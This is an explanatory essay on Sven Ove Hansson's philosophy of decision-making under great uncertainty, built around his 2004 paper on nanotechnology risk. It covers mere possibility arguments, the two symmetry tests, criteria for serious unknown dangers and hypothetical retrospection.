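# Sven Ove Hansson's "Great Uncertainty About Small Things" and the ethics of nanotechnology risk

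## Why risk analysis could not judge future nanotechnology

Sven Ove Hansson's *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2004) is a philosophy paper on how to reason about technologies that nobody has built yet. Its example is nanotechnology, the making of materials and devices on the scale of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). In the early 2000s, enthusiasts expected nanotechnology to cure cancer and solve the energy problem, critics feared that it might replace the human race, and nobody could say how probable any of this was. Hansson argued that risk analysis, the discipline that normally assesses a technology's dangers, had little to contribute to such a debate, and he proposed studying the arguments instead.

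Hansson, a Swedish philosopher born in 1951, had firsthand experience of regulating technology. He sat on Sweden's Products Control Board, which dealt with chemicals, and from 1981 to 1992 on its National Board for Spent Nuclear Fuel. He earned doctorates in theoretical and practical philosophy, and in 2000 he became a professor at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. Much of his work concerns risk, logic and decision theory (the study of how to choose rationally between options).

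The paper appeared in Techné, a philosophy of technology journal, in the special issue *Nanotech Challenges, Part 1* (2004), which also included a paper on uncertainty by Alexei Grinbaum and Jean-Pierre Dupuy. The PDF is dated Winter 2004, but the journal's web version is dated Spring 2005. Hansson's *List of Publications in English* (2016) gives the year as 2004 and lists a reprint in Schummer and Baird's *Nanotechnology Challenges* (2006).

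### The debate of the early 2000s

Many of the fears went back to Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* described tiny robots that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. As the science writer Philip Ball recounted in his talk *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction* (2003), robots that copied themselves uncontrollably could take every living thing apart for raw material. Drexler pictured the swarm as a "grey goo", and by one estimate it could consume the biosphere in three or four hours. The idea reached a wide public in 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, suggested in *Wired* magazine that society should consider forgoing some technologies, perhaps including nanotechnology. Some lobbying groups called for a moratorium, and Michael Crichton wrote a bestselling thriller about such a swarm.

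Governments were paying for the research. The United States invested around $600 million in 2002, according to Ball, and Japan had raised its spending from $120 million in 1997 to $750 million. In their editorial *Nanotech Challenges, Part I*, Baird and Schummer (2004) observed that almost all the natural and engineering sciences were now taking part in the research. The products already on sale were modest, such as sunscreens with titanium dioxide crystals too small to leave a white film, and glass that helps to clean itself.

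The possibilities that Hansson collected from the debate were more far-reaching. Critics spoke of invisible eavesdropping devices, robots that replace soldiers, implants that control people, and self-replicating systems that supplant humanity. Enthusiasts promised cheap solar energy, synthetic organs, and devices in the bloodstream that would attack cancer cells or clear the arteries. Cryonics companies, which freeze the dead in the hope of reviving them, expected nanotechnology to make this possible.

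Hansson's argument is about future nanotechnologies, and nobody knew whether any of them was feasible. By contrast, toxicologists can use the methods they use for other chemicals to investigate whether the particles in a sunscreen harm the skin.

### What risk analysis needs

Risk analysis grew out of public concern about new technologies in the late 1960s. Its practitioners estimate the probability of an unwanted event, such as the accidental explosion of a bomb or a case of cancer from a chemical, and commonly multiply it by the severity of the event to get an expectation value. Hansson's *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (2005) gives the example of 200 deep-sea divers who each run a 0.1% risk of death in an operation, so the expected number of deaths is 200 × 0.001 = 0.2. Because these values can be added together, an analyst can total the dangers of a whole plant and compare the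 total with another plant's.

Risk analysis works best when accidents are frequent. Hansson's textbook *Decision Theory* (1994) gives the example of a region that expects 300 traffic deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With so many accidents, random variation evens out, and compulsory belts will save about a hundred people a year. But a single decision about a rare event might be a choice between a probability of 0.001 that fifty people die and a probability of 0.1 that one person dies. The first option has the lower expected toll, 0.05 deaths against 0.1, but nobody can know that it will lead to fewer deaths in that one case.

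Either way, the analyst needs probabilities. If a car has been on the road for years, accident statistics show how often its airbag fails, but no such statistics exist for a new model with a new design. Even after decades of nuclear power, there have been too few severe reactor accidents to determine their frequency from accident records.

Analysts have tried to close the gap with fault trees, which break a major accident down into chains of smaller failures with known probabilities. Hansson illustrates a problem with this method using two safety valves. An accident happens only if both fail, and experience shows that a valve of this type has a 1 in 500 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures were independent, the chance of losing both would be 1/500 × 1/500, or 1/250,000. But the same faulty maintenance or extreme heat may ruin both valves. The chance that the first valve fails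 must therefore be multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has failed, which may be far higher than 1/500. If one failure in ten came from a cause that always disables both valves, the joint chance would be at least 1/5,000, fifty times the figure calculated by assuming independence.

In practice, no analyst can identify all such shared causes. Accidents also begin in ways that nobody anticipated, and staff are harder to predict than valves. Hansson still considers fault trees an efficient way to find a system's weak points, although they cannot be used to determine its total risk. In *From the casino to the jungle* (2009), he similarly described probabilistic risk analysis in general as a useful tool that needs to be supplemented with other methods. He thought older engineering practices, such as safety factors and multiple safety barriers, coped better with uncertainty.

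Hansson notes that people in the debate described the imagined nanodevices only by what they would do, never by how they would be built. Analysts could not draw a fault tree for such devices, because a fault tree needs components and an "implant that controls behaviour" has none until someone designs it. History was also a poor guide, since a technology's effects depend on how people respond to it through markets, politics and social conventions. In 1879, when the telephone existed but people were not yet in the habit of talking on it, an official of the British Post Office told the House of Commons that it would find little use in Britain because the country had plenty of boys to carry messages.

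Hansson argues that making decisions about new technologies is more like exploring a jungle than playing roulette. A gambler at a fair roulette wheel can calculate the chance of every gain and loss. An explorer entering an unexplored part of the jungle knows that there are tigers and poisonous snakes but can only guess at the chance of an attack, and there are probably also dangerous species that nobody has heard of. Hansson says that risk analysts who proceed as though they were in a casino suffer from "tuxedo syndrome". They and the people they advise may wrongly believe that they know what the dangers are and how large they are.

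### Risk, uncertainty and great uncertainty

Decision theorists distinguish risk from uncertainty. The economist Frank Knight separated measurable from unmeasurable risks in 1921, and R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave the distinction its standard textbook form in 1957. In Hansson's usage, people decide under *risk* when they know the possible outcomes and the probability of each, and under *uncertainty* when they do not know the probabilities or know them too imprecisely. He adds in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) that, strictly speaking, the only clear cases of risk are idealised ones with fair dice or coins. In other cases, people treat a probability as known because they could not otherwise make a decision.

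An umbrella example from Hansson's textbook shows why the difference matters. Taking the umbrella is worth 15 units whatever the weather, while leaving it at home is worth 18 if the day stays dry and nothing if it rains. If the probability of rain is 0.1, leaving it has an expected value of 0.9 × 18 = 16.2, so leaving it is better. If the probability is 0.5, that value falls to 9, so taking it is better. The two options are equal when the probability is one in six. Someone who knows only that the probability is between 5% and 99% is deciding under uncertainty and cannot settle the choice with this calculation, because either option could have the higher expected value.

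Even this person has a complete table of two options, two kinds of weather, and a value for each combination. Hansson uses the term *great uncertainty* for decisions in which parts of the table are missing. He set out the idea in *Decision-Making Under Great Uncertainty* (1996), with examples from environmental policy, and distinguished four components of great uncertainty.

The first is uncertainty of demarcation, where the options are not well determined. One example is nuclear waste, which Hansson knew about from his years on the board. The safest way to dispose of it may be discovered only after the waste has been buried. The parties may also disagree about what they are deciding. Waste experts tend to ask where to put the waste from existing reactors, while environmentalists ask what can be learned from the waste about the whole energy system.

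Uncertainty of consequences arises when the effects of at least one option are unknown. Hansson imagines a genetically altered earthworm that aerates the soil better than the common one and will displace it. In his example, biologists have answered every specific worry, such as erosion and disease. He thinks it would still not be irrational to refuse to introduce the worm, because it may have harmful effects that nobody has thought of. Risk analysis cannot assign probabilities to such effects.

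Under uncertainty of reliance, people do not know whether to trust what others tell them. Experts may give exact figures for the harm done by low doses of radiation, and anyone who is certain that the figures are right may face a decision under risk. But experts have been wrong before, and Hansson points out that for an outsider, the possibility that they are wrong again may be the main part of the danger.

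Uncertainty of values remains even when all the numbers are known. An example from the textbook, used there for a slightly different purpose, shows this. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would then have a 0.9 probability of dying, or vent the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a 0.001 risk of death each. Sending in the repairman gives 0.9 expected deaths, while venting the gas gives 10. A reasonable manager might still hesitate to send him in, unsure how much weight to give to the unfairness of putting so much danger on one person.

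In *Uncertainty and Control* (2017), Hansson adds to the list that people may not know when to decide, whether to gather more information first, or whether to settle everything at once. He also calls great uncertainty "deep uncertainty" in that book.

Hansson considered future nanotechnology an unusually clear example of great uncertainty. He does not apply each component of great uncertainty to it, but they are easy to find. Nobody knew which devices would become available to choose from, or what those devices would do once armies and hospitals had them. Experts disagreed, so a layperson had to decide whom to believe. George Whitesides, a leading nanoscientist at Harvard, called Drexler's atom-by-atom assemblers "less the solution of a problem than the hope for a miracle". It was also far from settled whether reviving the frozen dead would be a good thing.

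### From probabilities to arguments

The hopes for nanotechnology were uncertain in the same way as the fears, and for the same reasons. Hansson observed that people who promised cures seemed fully aware that the disasters were speculative, and people who warned of disasters saw that the cures were speculative too, but both played down the uncertainty of their own predictions. He offers no survey of the debate, and the description does not fit everyone. Drexler predicted both healing robots in the bloodstream and grey goo, and Ball doubted both. But if even a large share of the participants behaved this way, the possibilities raised in public were a biased sample, and nobody knew the true probabilities needed to correct the bias.

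When dangers are well defined, specialists such as toxicologists and structural engineers can supply much of what a decision-maker needs. Hansson argues that their knowledge solves less of the problem when the uncertainty is great, and that the structure and validity of the arguments then matter more. Specialists can still assess particular dangers. Ball was calm about grey goo because of his scientific judgement that Drexler's robots would not work and were far beyond anything laboratories could do. But ruling out one device does not provide probabilities for the others, and people continue to draw conclusions from them.

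Philosophers who specialise in informal logic, the study of reasoning in ordinary language, can assess whether those conclusions follow. Hansson called the field "uncertainty analysis" and found it promising but unexplored. He began with the kind of argument that both camps relied on most visibly, which goes directly from the claim that a technology *can* have a certain effect to the conclusion that society should develop it or leave it alone.

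## Arguments from mere possibility and Hansson's two tests

A *mere possibility argument*, in Hansson's terminology, draws a conclusion from the mere possibility that an action will have certain consequences. The negative form, which opponents of nanotechnology used, runs as follows:

- A can lead to B.
- B should not happen.
- Therefore, A should not happen.

The positive form, which its supporters used, has the same structure:

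- A can lead to B.
- B should happen.
- Therefore, A should happen.

In both forms, A might be the development of nanotechnology. B might be a new means of mind control in the negative form and a device that clears plaque from the arteries in the positive form.

The first premise is a weak claim, true as long as nobody can rule B out. The second is a value judgement that few would dispute in these examples. But the conclusion does not logically follow, because A may have other effects and B may happen without A. Hansson devised a test for each of these gaps.

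People sometimes say that something "can" happen when they could make a stronger claim. Hansson imagines someone warning a smoker that cigarettes can kill. The smoker replies that, according to the newspapers, eggs, meat and milk can kill too, and nobody can give up everything. The first speaker answers that the dangers of these foods are quite uncertain, whereas scientists have shown that smoking kills about half of smokers prematurely. The warning is now an argument from probability rather than mere possibility, and the smoker's reply no longer works. Hansson doesn't pursue this way of strengthening arguments, partly because he thinks it sensible to study the simpler arguments first, and partly because people often lack the knowledge to do it for nanotechnology.

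### When a mere possibility is reason enough

A mere possibility can be a good reason to act. In Hansson's example, a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone tells him to stop because it might be loaded. Heeding the warning seems reasonable, even though nobody has any reason to believe the pistol is loaded.

Hansson contrasts this with the argument that research on nanodevices that would deliver drugs to a target organ should stop, because the devices might have severe toxic effects that appear only after many years of use. He finds this argument much less persuasive than the warning about the pistol, because the devices might also cure diseases more efficiently than current therapies.

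In both cases, the possible harm is grave and there is no particular evidence for it. But the visitor loses only a moment's amusement by putting the pistol down, while patients may lose a better treatment if the research stops. The visitor also has a safe alternative, which patients may lack because the drugs they would take instead could also have undiscovered toxic effects.

### Specific and unspecific possibilities

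People can construct an unlimited number of mere possibility arguments. Hansson observes that almost any action could have extremely good or extremely bad consequences because causation is so chaotic. For example, almost any action could start a social conflict that ends in war, but so could any alternative, including doing nothing. The possibility of war is *unspecific* unless there is some reason to think it more credible after one option than after another. An unspecific possibility gives no guidance in choosing between the options, and Hansson would leave it out of most decisions.

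Hansson tests whether a possibility is specific by comparing the technology with other possible future technologies. If the argument applies equally well to some of them, it is no reason to single out this one. He gives further examples in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic* (2020): any new medical treatment could have lethal side effects that nobody predicted, and terrorists could find an unforeseen use for any new device.

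Hansson warns of two fallacies. One is to consider only the possibilities that somebody has already put forward. An example, which Hansson describes in the later paper, is a 1969 scare about "polywater", an alleged form of water that would grow by consuming ordinary water until it had destroyed all life on Earth. Some people proposed precautions, although the story was highly implausible chemically, and scientists soon showed that the substance did not exist. Hansson sees no obvious reason to single out polywater from all the other chemical doomsday stories that people could invent.

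The other fallacy is to select the possibilities that support one's own view and neglect those that count against it. The two fallacies can overlap, but even an impartial person can commit the first by working from someone else's list of possibilities. Hansson thinks biased selection is especially likely when resourceful or passionate stakeholders have mobilised on only one side of an issue. The public may then wrongly believe that all the possibilities support the same conclusion.

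### The test of alternative effects

The *test of alternative effects* is a search for an opposite possible effect of the same action that is no less plausible and at least as important. If B′ stands for this other effect, the reply to a negative argument has the following form:

- If A happens, B′ is no less plausible than B.
- Achieving B′ is at least as urgent as preventing B.
- Therefore, A should happen.

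In the reply to a positive argument, B′ is something bad. Preventing it is at least as urgent as achieving B, and the conclusion is that A should not happen.

Hansson admits in a note that these conclusions are sometimes too strong. If achieving B′ is exactly as urgent as preventing B, the reply shows that B is not a sufficient reason to reject A, but not that anyone should go ahead with A. The same caveat applies to all his schemas.

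His simplest example is the critics' argument that nanotechnology might lead to brain implants that control people's behaviour. Hansson writes that anyone who evaluates this argument must also consider implants that could help disabled people regain control of their movements and sensory contact with their bodies. He does not say which possibility is weightier. In 2020, he argued that it would be very hard to build a harmless device that interacts with more than a minuscule fraction of the brain's activity, and that nobody seemed to have proposed a credible way to do it. He thought personality changes were a more realistic concern, since they are a known side effect of brain surgery. If he is right, implants that control behaviour are less plausible than implants that help disabled people, and the critics would do better to base their argument on personality changes.

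The therapeutic implants are only a possibility, so Hansson's tests apply to them too. If engineers could build them equally well without nanotechnology, they would not be a reason to develop it. Under the same condition, implants that control behaviour would not be a reason against developing it.

In a longer example, Hansson considers the argument by critics of nanotechnology that armies could use flying robots the size of insects to attack. He cites a 2001 book by Jürgen Altmann on the military uses of microsystems for this possibility. Hansson replies that if such robots are feasible, armies could equally well use them to gather intelligence. If reliable intelligence on both sides makes war less likely, the robots could help to prevent one. He concedes that this assumption is controversial, but so is the critics' assumption that more efficient weapons make wars more likely or more destructive.

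The critics could then point out that terrorists might use the robots too. This is a better argument, because mutual intelligence between states would not restrain a terrorist group. Hansson suggests one could reply that intelligence-gathering robots could make it much harder for terrorists to hide. The strength of that reply depends on questions neither side raised at the start, such as who would get the robots first and whether the robots would be better at finding people or at killing them. Hansson leaves the dispute open. He thinks the test is useful because it makes people examine the argument and its assumptions carefully.

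### The test of alternative causes

The *test of alternative causes* is a search for a comparable effect that is no less plausible if the action is not taken. Against a negative argument, the schema is:

- B′ is no less plausible without A than B is with A.
- Preventing B′ is at least as urgent as preventing B.
- Therefore, A should happen.

In the reply to a positive argument, one premise is that achieving B′ is at least as urgent as achieving B, and the conclusion is that A should not happen. B′ can also be the same effect as B, which makes the urgency premise unnecessary. If that effect is equally plausible with or without A, the reply can only cancel the original argument.

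Hansson applies the test to the "nano divide", the fear that nanotechnology will widen the gap between people who have access to it and people who do not. He argues that such a gap is equally plausible for any new technology that could improve people's lives. The world already has large divides in sanitation, food technology, medicine and information technology. If governments refused to fund nanotechnology, other technologies would get more money and would likely follow the same pattern. The nano divide does not seem to pass the test. Growing inequality is still serious, but it is not a reason to oppose nanotechnology in particular.

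The same test applies to hoped-for benefits. Some supporters of nanotechnology argued that it could provide cheap desalination. Hansson answers that nobody knows which technology, if any, will achieve this, and that it might be biotechnology. The prospect may be an argument for scientific and technological research in general, but to use it as an argument for nanotechnology, supporters would need a credible outline of a technical solution.

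In 2020 Hansson used both lines of reasoning against the claim that the vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella might cause autism. The claim goes back to a 1998 article based on falsified data, and later studies found no difference in autism between vaccinated and unvaccinated people. Activists still insist that a connection is possible, and science cannot exclude it with absolute certainty. Hansson replies that alternative causes, such as riding a merry-go-round or eating ice cream with strawberries, are possible in the same sense. He adds that an alternative effect is equally possible, namely that the vaccine *protects* against autism. These replies would be much weaker if the studies had found more autism among vaccinated children.

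Both tests counteract the first fallacy by requiring people to look for new possibilities, and the second by requiring them to look for ones that oppose the original argument. Hansson expects the tests to eliminate many untenable arguments, so that people can examine the remaining ones in more detail. The warning about the pistol passes both tests, because pulling the trigger has no possible benefit comparable to the visitor's life, and his death is far less plausible if he puts the pistol down. People can still introduce bias by applying the tests only to their opponents' arguments.

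### Objections to the tests

Hansson anticipated the objection that "no less plausible" sounds like "no less probable", even though he designed the tests for situations in which nobody knows the probabilities. He replies in a note that the condition holds if B′ is at least as plausible as B or if nobody can tell which is more plausible. People who use the tests therefore do not have to restate the argument in terms of plausibility. The condition is meant to stop them from arguing from mere possibilities when they have probabilistic information to the contrary. The smoker, for instance, cannot use the uncertain dangers of eggs and milk to cancel the known danger of cigarettes.

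This reply justifies cancelling an argument but not reversing it. Suppose a harm and a benefit each have a probability between 0.1% and 10%, and the benefit is twice as important as the harm. Nobody can tell which is more plausible, so according to the schema, A should happen. But if the harm has a probability of 10% and the benefit 0.1%, the expected harm is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, while the expected benefit is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. If the probabilities are the other way round, the expected benefit is 0.2 and the expected harm 0.001. The possible benefit is therefore a good reply to someone who thinks the possible harm is decisive, but it doesn't show that A should happen.

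One could avoid this problem by treating the two probabilities as equal, but that really would bring probability back, and the assumption is controversial. Gregor Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, observes that most Bayesian statisticians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, seem to concede that no starting probabilities are free of subjective judgement.

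Other philosophers would welcome using probabilities again. Wolfgang Schwarz argues that any minimally rational agent can always assign them, because all the rules for deciding without them are terrible. On his view, the visitor could put the pistol down simply because even a small probability of death outweighs a moment's fun. The tests would then be a way to check whether an estimate had left out important outcomes.

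Three further objections come from analysing the schemas and not from published criticism of the tests, although published work bears on each. One is that the result can depend on how broadly people describe an effect. It is easy to find other technologies that could cause "growing inequality", but much harder to find others that would let one company own the only treatment for a certain disease through its patents on a nanodevice. The result can also depend on how people describe the alternative to nanotechnology. Hansson assumes that the money withheld from nanotechnology would go to other new technologies. If it went to sanitation in poor countries, inequality might well shrink.

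An opponent could try to defeat the warning about the pistol by imagining some disaster that might follow if the visitor puts it down. This reply fails because the disaster is less plausible than a shot from a loaded pistol, so the tests require at least rough judgements of plausibility. Betz cites a related point that Hansson made in 1997. When people decide under deep uncertainty, where they draw the line between the possible and the impossible matters as much as which decision rule they choose. Describing both effects in equal detail would make the tests harder to manipulate, though Hansson's schemas do not require it.

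Another difficulty is that a possible benefit may not make up for an irreversible harm. If self-replicating machines replaced humanity, no cure for cancer would compensate for it. The schema allows for this, since people can judge preventing the harm to be more urgent than achieving the benefit. But it has only two options, A and not-A, and society can also wait. A cure that comes twenty years late is a serious loss to the people who die in the meantime, but later generations can still have it, whereas nobody can undo an extinction. In his 2004 paper, Hansson refers readers to his earlier criteria for serious possibilities, which include effects without limits in space or time, but he does not build them into the tests.

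Philosophers who study precaution have tried to specify when people should base a decision on the worst case. Betz cites Stephen Gardiner, whose conditions include one from John Rawls: people must care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. The visitor with the pistol meets this condition, but a patient waiting for a better drug does not. According to Jeroen Hopster, all scholars working on the precautionary principle seem to agree that the threat must also be a realistic possibility, not a far-fetched fantasy. An irreversible harm therefore deserves extra weight, but being able to imagine one is not enough to settle a decision.

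Finally, people can only compare the urgency of two effects if they know how to value them, and uncertainty about values is one of the components of great uncertainty. Someone who cares most about privacy and someone who cares most about preventing terrorism could both apply the test of alternative effects correctly to the insect-sized robots and reach opposite conclusions. Betz gives an example of such a conflict from the debate on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. He writes that it may be impossible to accept the precautionary principle, sustainability goals and a general ban on risky technologies all at once, so anyone who takes a position has to balance them.

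The test of alternative causes is most reliable when B and B′ are the same effect, because this objection does not apply when there is no difference in urgency to judge. People who disagree about how bad inequality is can still agree that nanotechnology does not make it more likely.

### Betz's assessment

Betz discusses the two tests as the *symmetry tests*, the name Hansson later gave the pair. In Betz's example, one person rejects an option because it might lead to a disaster, and an opponent answers that the proposed alternative might lead to an equally bad one. Betz considers both arguments "weak and preliminary", because more elaborate considerations will make them obsolete. But he suggests that they may serve as heuristics that help people build more complex and robust arguments piece by piece. Hansson held a similar view in 2004, when he called the tests only a first beginning and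 wanted an extensive study of the arguments people actually use.

Betz also employs the idea behind the tests in his own account of reasoning from best and worst cases, where he notes that one general premise can be understood as an implementation of them. If people can put numbers on the best and worst cases of an option, they can combine them in a weighted average:

β × value of the best case + (1 − β) × value of the worst case

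The value of the worst case is normally negative, and β is the weight given to the best case, between 0 and 1. The Hurwicz criterion is the rule of choosing the option with the highest score. Leonid Hurwicz proposed it in 1951 for situations with too little evidence to support probabilities, as *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that continuing the drug-delivery research has a best case worth 100 and a worst case worth −60, while stopping it has a best case worth 10 and a worst case worth −10. If β is 0.5, continuing scores 50 − 30 = 20 and stopping scores 5 − 5 = 0, so the research should continue. If β is 0.3, continuing scores 30 − 42 = −12 and stopping scores 3 − 7 = −4, so the research should stop. The two options score the same when β is about 0.36.

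To use the criterion, people must look for good and bad outcomes of both options, as Hansson's tests are also meant to make them do. They no longer need to match each harm with a benefit, but they must choose β, and people who disagree about how cautious to be will choose different values. Before comparing the options, they must also set aside unspecific possibilities. If they counted every conceivable outcome, both options could have a devastating war as their worst case, and they would learn little from the comparison.

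## How Hansson turned the tests into a longer procedure

An argument that passes both tests is relevant to the decision, but the tests do not show how much weight it deserves. Someone deciding about a technology may be left with several such arguments on each side and no probabilities to weigh them with. In the last note of his 2004 paper, Hansson suggested evaluating these arguments with criteria he had published in 1996. He later added a method for reaching the decision itself, and in 2011 he combined all these tools in a five-step procedure.

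### Which unknown dangers are serious

Hansson devised the criteria in his 1996 paper on great uncertainty for dangers that nobody has been able to specify. The builders of the first nuclear bomb worried that it might start a reaction that spread through the atmosphere, and their calculations convinced them that it would not. But no calculation could have ruled out a catastrophe that nobody had thought of. Almost any action could cause such a catastrophe, so people need a way to tell when the worry deserves attention.

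One criterion is novelty, because unknown effects come mainly from new and untested phenomena. A rise in government pensions could conceivably lead to a nuclear war, but governments have raised pensions many times. They have much less experience with releasing new substances into the stratosphere.

Another is the absence of limits in space or time. If people know that the effects of an action will stay in one place or end soon, they know roughly how bad things could get, even if they do not know how likely harm is. Global emissions and pesticides that do not break down have no such limits.

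The third criterion is interference with complex systems in balance, such as ecosystems and the atmosphere. People may be unable to restore the balance after a major disturbance, even if they discover that it was a mistake. Hansson says the same of economic systems, and sees this as an argument for piecemeal rather than drastic economic reforms.

An earlier version of the list began with asymmetry, meaning that one option involves more uncertainty than another, as introducing the altered earthworm does. Hansson may have dropped asymmetry from his later lists because the two tests already look for differences between the options.

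In nanotechnology, the criteria separate possibilities that the tests treat alike. Self-replicating machines that escaped into the environment would meet all three. A device that delivers drugs to one organ would be new too, but any toxic effects would probably be limited to the patients who received it, and doctors could stop using it.

The criteria don't help decide whether a danger is real. Polywater meets all three, because it would have been new, and it would have spread across the planet and destroyed every ecosystem. Hansson points out that if scientists had heeded the warning, they would not have tried to repeat the polywater experiments, and people might still not know that polywater does not exist. The criteria are also one-sided, because they pick out serious dangers but have no counterpart for serious benefits.

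### Judging a decision from several futures

Hansson's method for making the decision is *hypothetical retrospection*, in which people judge a decision now by asking whether they could defend it later in each of several possible futures. He presented it in *Hypothetical Retrospection* (2007) as a framework for moral argument under risk and uncertainty.

Hansson starts from what people say after accidents. A company that had followed expected-value reasoning consistently could defend a fatal accident as an acceptable part of a policy that was beneficial overall. Companies seldom do this. They usually admit they should have done more or blame someone else, and accident investigators ask how to prevent a similar event, not whether the expected value was favourable. Hansson concludes that expected-value reasoning is unstable because it looks much less satisfactory after an accident, and he wants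 people to make decisions they can still defend afterwards.

Someone who declines to invest in a risky company may regret the decision when the company makes its shareholders rich, and still think it was right given what he knew. Hansson therefore requires people to judge a decision by the information available when they made it, not by whether they would regret it. They must also use their present moral values, even if they expect those to change, and consider everything that happens along the way as well as the final result.

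The method has three main steps:

1. For each option, look for the possible futures in which it would be hardest to defend.
2. Imagine looking back from each of those futures, and judge whether the decision was morally acceptable given what was known at the time.
3. Choose an option that is acceptable from all of them. If there is none, choose the option whose worst judgement is the least bad.

In Hansson's example, a factory owner installs an expensive fire alarm in a building he will use only temporarily. If there is never a fire, he can still defend the purchase, because the alarm might have saved lives. If there is a fire, he may wish he had bought a much more expensive sprinkler system, but he can reply that a fire was improbable and that paying for sprinklers would have made other investments impossible. The alarm is therefore defensible in both futures, because in each one the owner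 can appeal to what might have happened instead.

Hansson thinks that there may be cases where no option is acceptable in every future. Suppose the owner found some fault with each option, and scored how seriously it violated moral requirements on a scale where 0 is fully acceptable. With invented numbers, the result might be:

| Option | If there is no fire | If there is a fire | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
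| No protection | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Alarm | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Sprinklers | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The owner should choose the alarm, because its worst score is lower than any other option's. The scores measure how wrong the decision was rather than how bad the outcome is, so this differs from the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. A fire that sprinklers would have put out could be terrible, yet the lack of sprinklers might deserve only a 3 because a fire was so improbable. The owner can thus use the probabilities he has without assigning one to every event.

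Hansson thinks people usually have more moral freedom when probabilities are uncertain. If a doctor has good evidence that one drug cures 80% of patients like hers and another cures 70%, and the drugs are otherwise alike, she is arguably obliged to prescribe the first. If both figures are uncertain, she has a better claim to be free to choose either. Hansson calls this effect "uncertainty transduction". It fits awkwardly with his criteria of seriousness, since great uncertainty about an irreversible harm is supposed to be a reason for caution. He says only that uncertainty generally tends to widen the range of acceptable options, and that its moral effects can go in different directions.

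Looking back from a particular future also makes it harder to ignore who was harmed. Standard risk-benefit analysis adds up everyone's risks and benefits, so one person's gain can cancel out another's loss. Hansson starts from each person's right not to be exposed to risk by others, though other considerations can override this right. He considers a risk acceptable if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's own advantage. For instance, people accept the danger from other drivers because they are allowed to drive too. By this standard, the developers of a nanodevice could not justify endangering bystanders merely by pointing to larger benefits for its users.

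One objection is that the method adds nothing, because people use the knowledge and values they already have and could evaluate the options directly, without imagining themselves looking back from the future. Hansson replies that hindsight makes moral reflection more serious and concrete, and so can change its outcome. Many severe accidents result from careless acts that nobody could defend afterwards. He suggests that the simple advice to make a decision they could defend even if an accident happened might be more useful to risk managers than many cost-benefit analyses.

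This reply depends on how people think, and in 2007 Hansson had no data from applications of the method. He left open whether the method would help people agree. His experience of risk management gave him some hope, because he had found that disagreements after an accident are mostly about who should have acted, not what should have been done.

The method is harder to apply to the most extreme fears about nanotechnology. If self-replicating machines had replaced humanity, nobody would be left to look back. Hansson allows for this by letting people imagine an evaluator who shares their moral standards. But people can only look back from futures they have thought of, so the method depends on a thorough search for possible futures first.

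### The five steps

In 2020, Hansson referred readers to two earlier works for a fuller discussion of his tools. One was *Coping with the Unpredictable Effects of Future Technologies* (2011), in which he argued that people should stop trying to predict what new technologies will do and instead base decisions on systematic studies of alternative futures.

Hansson sees a failure of prediction in technology assessment as well as in risk analysis. In 1972 the United States Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment to foresee the consequences of new technologies, and the office published more than 700 reports before it closed in 1995. Hansson thinks assessors have brought important matters to public attention but have been unable to predict how technologies will develop. For example, users may respond to a safety device by taking more risks. Early commentators on television expected people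 to use it for surveillance and did not foresee home entertainment.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Search for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Evaluate them scientifically, which may refute some and make others more specific.
3. Apply the two symmetry tests.
4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are, using the criteria of novelty, effects without limits in space or time, and interference with complex systems.
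5. Use hypothetical retrospection to find a course of action that will be defensible afterwards.

The tests that made up the whole method in 2004 are now the third step. People now begin by collecting arguments on all sides, instead of looking for a reply to someone's argument. This should make it harder to apply the tests only to an opponent's claims. The scientific evaluation is also a separate step that comes before any judgement of seriousness, so a scare like the one about polywater should fail before anyone considers how terrible the feared outcome would be.

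The fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth led to a lawsuit to stop the Large Hadron Collider, then under construction near Geneva. Hansson says a major reason the argument could be dismissed is that particles from outer space, with energies at least as high, constantly bombard the planet. This finding bears on three of the steps. It is scientific evidence that such collisions are harmless, since the Earth has survived them. The collisions would also happen without the collider, so the argument fails the test of alternative causes. And because they already happen in nature, the criterion of novelty does not apply either.

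The early history of genetic engineering fits the procedure in a different way. In July 1974, soon after the first experiments in modifying DNA, scientists voluntarily suspended some of this research. At a conference in February 1975, they agreed that the dangers were manageable and resumed the work with agreed safeguards. Hansson thinks that massive evidence has since confirmed that they were right to resume. The pause would have been easy to defend in hypothetical retrospection, because it delayed the research by about seven months and would have prevented harm if the experiments had been dangerous.

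Precautions can outlast the uncertainty that justified them. Hansson complains that activists and many ethicists still treat genetic modification as a new technology with largely unknown effects, decades after scientists settled the original questions. He also cites blood donation. In the early 1980s, when HIV threatened the blood supply, countries worldwide permanently barred men who have sex with men from giving blood. Better blood tests later made a lifelong ban unnecessary, although Hansson accepts that a waiting period was still needed because tests can miss recent infections. By 2020, quite a few countries had shortened the ban to 12 months, but many still had a lifelong ban, which made donors scarcer and may have encouraged discrimination.

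These cases suggest that people should repeat the procedure as evidence accumulates, which none of the five steps requires. A decision-maker could set a date for reconsidering the decision and, in the fifth step, ask whether a precaution would still be defensible if the danger turned out not to exist.

### Public seminars

Hansson and the philosopher Marion Godman tried a related method, which they called *convergence seminars*, with members of the public. They held the seminars on nanobiotechnology, which combines nanotechnology with biology, in Visby (Sweden), Sheffield (Britain), Lublin (Poland) and Porto (Portugal), and published the results in 2009.

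Each seminar had three phases. Participants first split into three groups, each of which discussed a different scenario of the future. They then formed three new groups, each with members from all three original groups, so people who had thought about different futures had to compare their conclusions. Finally, everyone met for a summary discussion. Different people could speak for different futures in the seminars, whereas in hypothetical retrospection one person has to imagine several futures in turn and argue from each.

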